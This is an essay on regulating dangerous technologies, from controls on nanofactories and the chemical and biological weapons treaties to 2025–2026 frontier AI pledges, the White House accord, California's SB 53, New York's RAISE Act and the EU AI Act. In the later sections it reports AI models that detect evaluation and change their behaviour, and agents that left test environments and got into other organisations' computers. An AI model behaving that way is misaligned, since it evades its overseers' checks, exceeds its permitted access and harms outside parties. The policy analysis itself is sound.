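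Military control might appeal to governments because the stakes are so high. Reynolds warns against it with a story about nuclear secrecy. In 1953 a scientist who had left the American weapons programme wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission to ask for an approved safe. He wanted to store calculations that he had done in his own laboratory and believed would count as highly classified. He had no security clearance, so it was illegal for him to possess his own calculations, and the commission considered him impossible to clear.

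Reynolds argues that nanotechnology would produce more such cases because many more people have the relevant knowledge. Secret programmes also get less outside scrutiny, so their products may be less reliable. If the technology led to cures for cancer or ageing, a military monopoly would let officials decide who received them.

Reynolds proposed light regulation that would require laboratories to contain self-copying machines and design them so that they could not survive outside. Governments might also license people who worked with the riskiest kinds and restrict exports. He considered professional ethics most important, because colleagues can notice misconduct that an official would miss. His model was the regulation of recombinant DNA, which he regarded as largely soft law, although the NIH guidelines were compulsory for institutions that NIH funded.

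That precedent supports only part of Reynolds's case. The NIH guidelines dealt with accidents, whereas he writes that the real problem with nanotechnology is abuse. A professional culture could help to expose a reckless colleague, but it has little influence over a military laboratory whose staff believe they are defending their country. Reynolds concedes that professional ethics would not be enough alone.

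His objections to prohibition are also weaker against Freitas's narrower moratorium. A machine that forages in nature and copies itself is much easier to define than nanotechnology. If Phoenix and Drexler are right that factories do not need such machines, banning them would do industry very little harm.

### An international authority

Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 and proposed much tighter control. They would restrict what a molecular factory could make rather than who could own one.

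Phoenix and Treder proposed molecular factories, each about the size of a microwave oven, that would stay connected to a central library of approved designs. Each factory would refuse to make any design that lacked a cryptographic signature, and would permanently disable itself if someone disconnected it. Inventors could design new products from blocks of about a billion atoms, which would be too large to form a new molecular factory, and computers could approve many of these designs automatically. Phoenix and Treder wanted the factories to be widely available so that fewer people would have a reason to build an unrestricted one.

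They thought the controls could be "virtually unbreakable", and the plan requires them to be almost that secure. They acknowledged that anyone who defeated the controls could make an unrestricted factory and distribute copies of it. If 100 million households each owned a factory, and each factory had a one-in-a-billion chance of being hacked in a given year, the chance that at least one would be hacked would be about 10 per cent a year and 63 per cent over a decade. A flaw shared by every factory of one model would be worse, unless the authority found it first and shut them all down. Whoever ran the library would also control much of the world's manufacturing.

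Treder wanted an international body to run such a system. In October 2003 he warned that creating it might take as long as twenty years, and that the technology could arrive sooner (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003)). According to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), the centre feared that people would make dangerous weapons secretly or in large numbers, and expected the system to be extremely difficult to design and even harder to put into practice. Treder (2006), in *Global Geoethical Implementation of Nanofactory Production*, concluded that the system would probably need a treaty organisation. In 2008 he said that most people had dismissed the idea as unachievable, ill-advised or both.

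More than twenty years after Treder's warning, neither the authority nor the technology exists, and the delay has so far done no harm. But if a government waits to act until a working factory exists, it might have only days before the factory's owners could make a million more.

### What two weapons treaties achieved

Joy pointed to the treaties on biological and chemical weapons as evidence that countries could renounce a dangerous technology. The two treaties are useful to compare because only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors.

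| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| Inspectors | None | A permanent organisation in The Hague |
| Destruction of stocks | Members reported on themselves | Inspectors verified the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes, completed in July 2023 |
| Best-known breaches | The Soviet weapons programme | Syrian attacks, and Russia's use of nerve agents |

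The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and began to expand its secret weapons programme at about the time it signed. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth. Other members could have complained to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Negotiations to add inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

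The chemical convention has done much better. Its inspectors check factories that handle certain chemicals, and they watched members destroy every stockpile they had declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and international investigators later found that its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017, and less than six months later someone used a Soviet-designed nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied responsibility.

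The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of almost any site in another member's territory at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Inspectors are therefore good at confirming what a government shows them but have had much less success in finding concealed activity.

A treaty can still be useful after a breach. Removing 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons was a great achievement even though some governments kept a little, because a few kilograms of nerve agent can do only limited harm. A breach would matter much more for a weapon that copies itself, because a country that secretly kept one working replicator could use it to rebuild the whole arsenal.

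### Treaties and enforcement

Two treaties are too few to show what treaties generally achieve. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties on subjects from human rights to the environment. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended, but most others did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design choice that showed the potential to make those other kinds of treaty more effective.

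The review has the same difficulty as the studies of Responsible Care. Countries choose which treaties to join, and they may accept strict enforcement only where they already mean to comply. The reviewed studies also cover only a small fraction of the more than 250,000 treaties. Still, the finding fits the two weapons conventions. Inspectors identified the Syrian air force as responsible for attacks, but the other members' main formal response was to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021, including its vote.

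A country that breaks a trade treaty can lose access to its partners' markets, a serious penalty that is easy to impose. The Foresight Institute's proposal to exclude rule-breakers from markets uses the same idea, but the penalty would be hard to reproduce for molecular nanotechnology. A country with molecular factories could make most goods at home from common materials, so it would have less to fear from losing its trade. The threat would therefore be strongest before anyone had the technology.

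Another problem, according to Jacobstein, is that molecular manufacturing is not itself a weapon. He compares it to chemistry rather than chemical weapons, and thinks a treaty might cover particular military uses but should leave the general technology alone. He also notes that international control of nuclear weapons has worked partly because their raw materials are scarce, whereas a molecular factory could use carbon, which is abundant. But he expects better sensors to make cheating easier to detect, as long as inspectors have more advanced technology than the cheats.

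A treaty against foraging, self-copying machines could be short and would not restrict legitimate manufacturers. It would give scientists a clear rule and a reason to report colleagues who broke it, though a government determined to cheat could probably hide a small programme. Limits on ordinary weapons would be harder to maintain, even between governments that allowed inspections, because if factories could double in number every hour, an inspector's count of missiles might be out of date within a day.

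## Pledges and statutes for frontier AI

Plans for controlling molecular factories are untested because nobody has built one, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day, already exists. A few large companies make most of it. Governments worry that such systems could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could act outside their developers' control. The leading developers have signed voluntary pledges since 2023, and California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws that cover many of the same companies. AI developers face pledges and statutes at the same time, whereas the EPA asked nanomaterial firms to volunteer their data and took nine more years to require it.

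### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight promises to the White House. These included testing their models before release, publicly reporting the models' abilities and limits, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

The promises left some of the hardest decisions open. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended" but did not explain how they would decide when to do so. Meta already let anyone download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies were more reluctant to release theirs, and the promise allowed both policies.

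The companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would set its own thresholds for severe risk, keep its models below them, and give named people the responsibility and resources to do so. A company that could not keep a model below its thresholds would not develop or release that model. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 organisations that agreed. They were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

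### How well companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed the 2023 promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and gave credit only for what a company had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero there, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

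A company with a low score may still have kept its promise. It may guard its weights well and not disclose how, since the details would help a thief. But outsiders cannot distinguish that company from one that has done nothing, and only publicity enforced the pledge.

A company can also fully keep a promise that is weak. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) therefore assessed the content of 12 frameworks that companies published after Seoul. It used 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, a demanding standard for a young industry. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among its rivals on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so a large part of the shortfall was not due to gaps in the science.

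The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, had a panel of experts grade eight developers for the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a C+ each, and five of the eight got a D or worse. The grades reflect the panel's judgement about what developers ought to do, which is broader than compliance.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six systems of oversight, including the EU's AI Act and the developers' voluntary commitments, on a four-point scale from "strong" to "failing". Across the six, the ability of affected people to challenge decisions was under strain more consistently than the ability to correct the AI system. Rost made all the ratings alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The sample also cannot show whether capable AI is hard to govern or whether its governance is weak because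 the developers designed it that way.

Rost's test for accountability is useful whatever one thinks of the ratings. It has three parts: outsiders can see what an organisation does, a competent body can make it explain itself, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates American regulation of medical devices "strong" because the regulator can order recalls and take products off the market. For AI pledges, the scoring studies provide some of the visibility, but the pledges of 2023 and 2024 gave no body the power to impose consequences.

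### When companies changed their own policies

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Karnofsky had suggested a similar escape clause for if-then commitments.

Anthropic dropped a more basic promise in February 2026, according to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Its 2023 policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. The company argued that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace of development. That may well be right, but it was just as true in 2023, and the promise was valuable only if the company kept it when rivals were close.

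Other companies published their safety documents late. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took six. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the safety documentation some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, which the company denied.

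Voluntary codes are supposed to have the advantage of being easy to revise, and some of these changes may have been sensible responses to new evidence. NIH also relaxed its recombinant DNA guidelines several times. But NIH published its proposals for comment and did not sell the products of the research, whereas an AI developer that loosens its own policy gets a model to market sooner.

### The White House accord

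On 29 September 2026, President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which the White House has since listed as SpaceX) signed a two-page agreement on AI safety.

The agreement goes by two names. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and so do Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the title of the signed document as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". These are the same text, with the same signatories and the same four layers of control:

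1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
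4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

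The accord originally had no dates either. The companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

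Even so, the best argument for the accord is its speed. The first deadlines fall three months after the signing, much sooner than an American agency could normally finish writing a rule. The accord also fits the administration's approach. The vice president said that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but says it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

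Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) accepts self-regulation as a component but argues that it will need to be backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also described the accord as a start and not "the only thing we will ever do", so the two sides are closer than they seem, though they differ over what should bring about the next step.

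The threat of a law gives companies little reason to act if the law is unlikely to pass, and a federal AI law looked unlikely in late 2026. Trump opposed legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. The companies still had reasons to sign pledges, including public alarm about security incidents and the risk of lawsuits. Those reasons may weaken, which would also weaken any penalty not written into law.

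Coverage is a smaller problem than it was for nanomaterials, because the six signatories include most of the leading American developers. But Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, as did Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. A British foundation published these ten principles for responsible development in December (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

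### What an audit would check

The third layer is the most promising part of the accord, because the pledges of 2023 and 2024 mostly left companies to assess themselves. Its value depends on who does the auditing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to leave out the largest risks. The gap is real, although Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter qualifications.

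Certification in Responsible Care failed because auditors checked a company's management system and not its results. AI audits would have the same problem even with better auditors, who are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", because the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A developer with a lax threshold and excellent records could pass.

Rost notes that recent AI models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Inspectors of chemical plants do not face this difficulty. An AI auditor may therefore need access to a model's training and internal workings as well as its answers, and Rost doubts that even full access would be enough.

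The accord also relies on executives listening to the second layer, the internal team. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored security concerns its staff raised months before a serious incident. The board committee could help, as Peach Bottom's board eventually did, if reports reach it without passing through the executives first.

Some in the industry want a permanent body to do the testing. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing how to create one (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release.

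FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, is a stronger model than it may appear, because most brokers have to join it by law, a federal agency supervises it, and it can fine members or expel them from the business. An AI body that companies could leave at will would not be comparable. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls Hassabis's proposal "obviously self-serving" but advises governments to take it up, provided the standards are enforceable and protect the public as well as the companies. *Governing AI Without Agencies* is more pessimistic. It favours industry self-regulation, with the federal government as a backstop, because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge an agency's rules.

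Rubio-Licht also describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI backs the bill, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for similar evaluators with "employee-like access". Such evaluators would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors more than INPO's visits every two years. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators alone cannot change a company's behaviour. Someone also has to set the standards, hear about failures and make the company correct them.

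### What the pauses bought

Two developers went beyond their pledges in 2026 and stopped some of their work. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also now review a model before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

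On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model do what its developers intend). No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable ones. Nine months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it would do.

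The delay in training probably did little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate of two to three days, around 6 per cent of the six weeks.

A pause by one developer can delay the first dangerous system by much less than the length of the pause. Suppose one developer would build the first such system on 1 June and its closest rival would follow ten days later. If only the leader pauses for six weeks, the rival builds it first, and the world gains ten days. If only the rival pauses, the world gains nothing. If both pause, the world gains the full six weeks. Smaller-scale research can reduce the gain further, because a company can use the better methods it finds during a pause when training resumes. Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research.

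Two or three days would be a poor result if the only purpose were to gain time, but a company can also use a pause to repair its own safeguards, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's account describes such repairs. Unilateral restraint is therefore much better suited to fixing a fault inside one company than to slowing a race between several. It also depends entirely on the company, because under a pledge no outsider could have ordered either pause or stopped the company from ending it early.

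### Company policies as legal duties in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about any critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The company must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

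Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, but it still decides what the framework says. It can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation without an agency to approve the rules. Because the state can enforce the framework, developers also have a reason to word it more vaguely.

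One early dispute concerned this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also act independently for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. If an agency had written the rule, the agency's interpretation would at least have carried some weight.

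Only the state's attorney general can seek the act's penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about ten minutes. A court case would also bring bad publicity and force the company to disclose documents, which might matter more than the fine. Duball reports that private lawyers have instead brought a class action against OpenAI over a security incident, relying on California's computer fraud law and also citing SB 53.

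New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act cannot be enforced until it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline.

Congress could override both laws. In June 2026 a leading developer proposed that Congress write the Californian and New York laws, and a similar Illinois bill, into federal law and bar the states from adding their own rules. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". A company that already complies with the state laws would lose little and gain a single set of rules. The proposal's value to the public depends on whether the federal version could become stricter later, because the states could no longer act if Congress did not.

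Federal officials also have less formal ways to influence developers. A June 2026 executive order encourages companies to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The framework behind the order was confidential, and in September a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

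The government can also coerce companies. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* argues that the administration used its authority over exports as a "kill switch" in an episode involving the Mythos and Fable models, and calls that authority unfettered and opaque. Such a power can stop a company quickly, but it is a poor substitute for a published rule because it leaves other companies with little idea of how to avoid the same treatment.

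### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has the strongest sanctions of these laws. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, have had to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) notes that the act's annexes specify the technical information developers must supply. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold.

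In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice under this binding law. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it has met its legal duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has the same duties under the act and has to prove in another way that it meets them, so it gains much less by refusing than it would in a purely voluntary scheme. The code can also be more detailed than the law and easier to revise, as supporters of soft law have long wanted.

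For the first year, the Commission could not penalise anyone. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

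The table compares the accord with the three laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Instrument | What it can compel | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nothing | None | Six companies have agreed to deadlines |
| SB 53, California | Publishing a safety framework and following it; incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026; a watchdog's complaint and a private lawsuit |
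| RAISE Act, New York | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment and reduction; evaluation by the Commission; limits on sale | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Commission reportedly planning its first investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI |

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left their test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Its powers were only four months old, so it was moving quickly by the standards of chemical regulation.

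The act may not cover the incidents under investigation. It exempts some research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the incidents are exempt, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the strongest penalties available would not apply to a dangerous model until its developer tried to sell it. California's law does cover models inside the company, but it mostly requires the company to report on them and keep its own promises.
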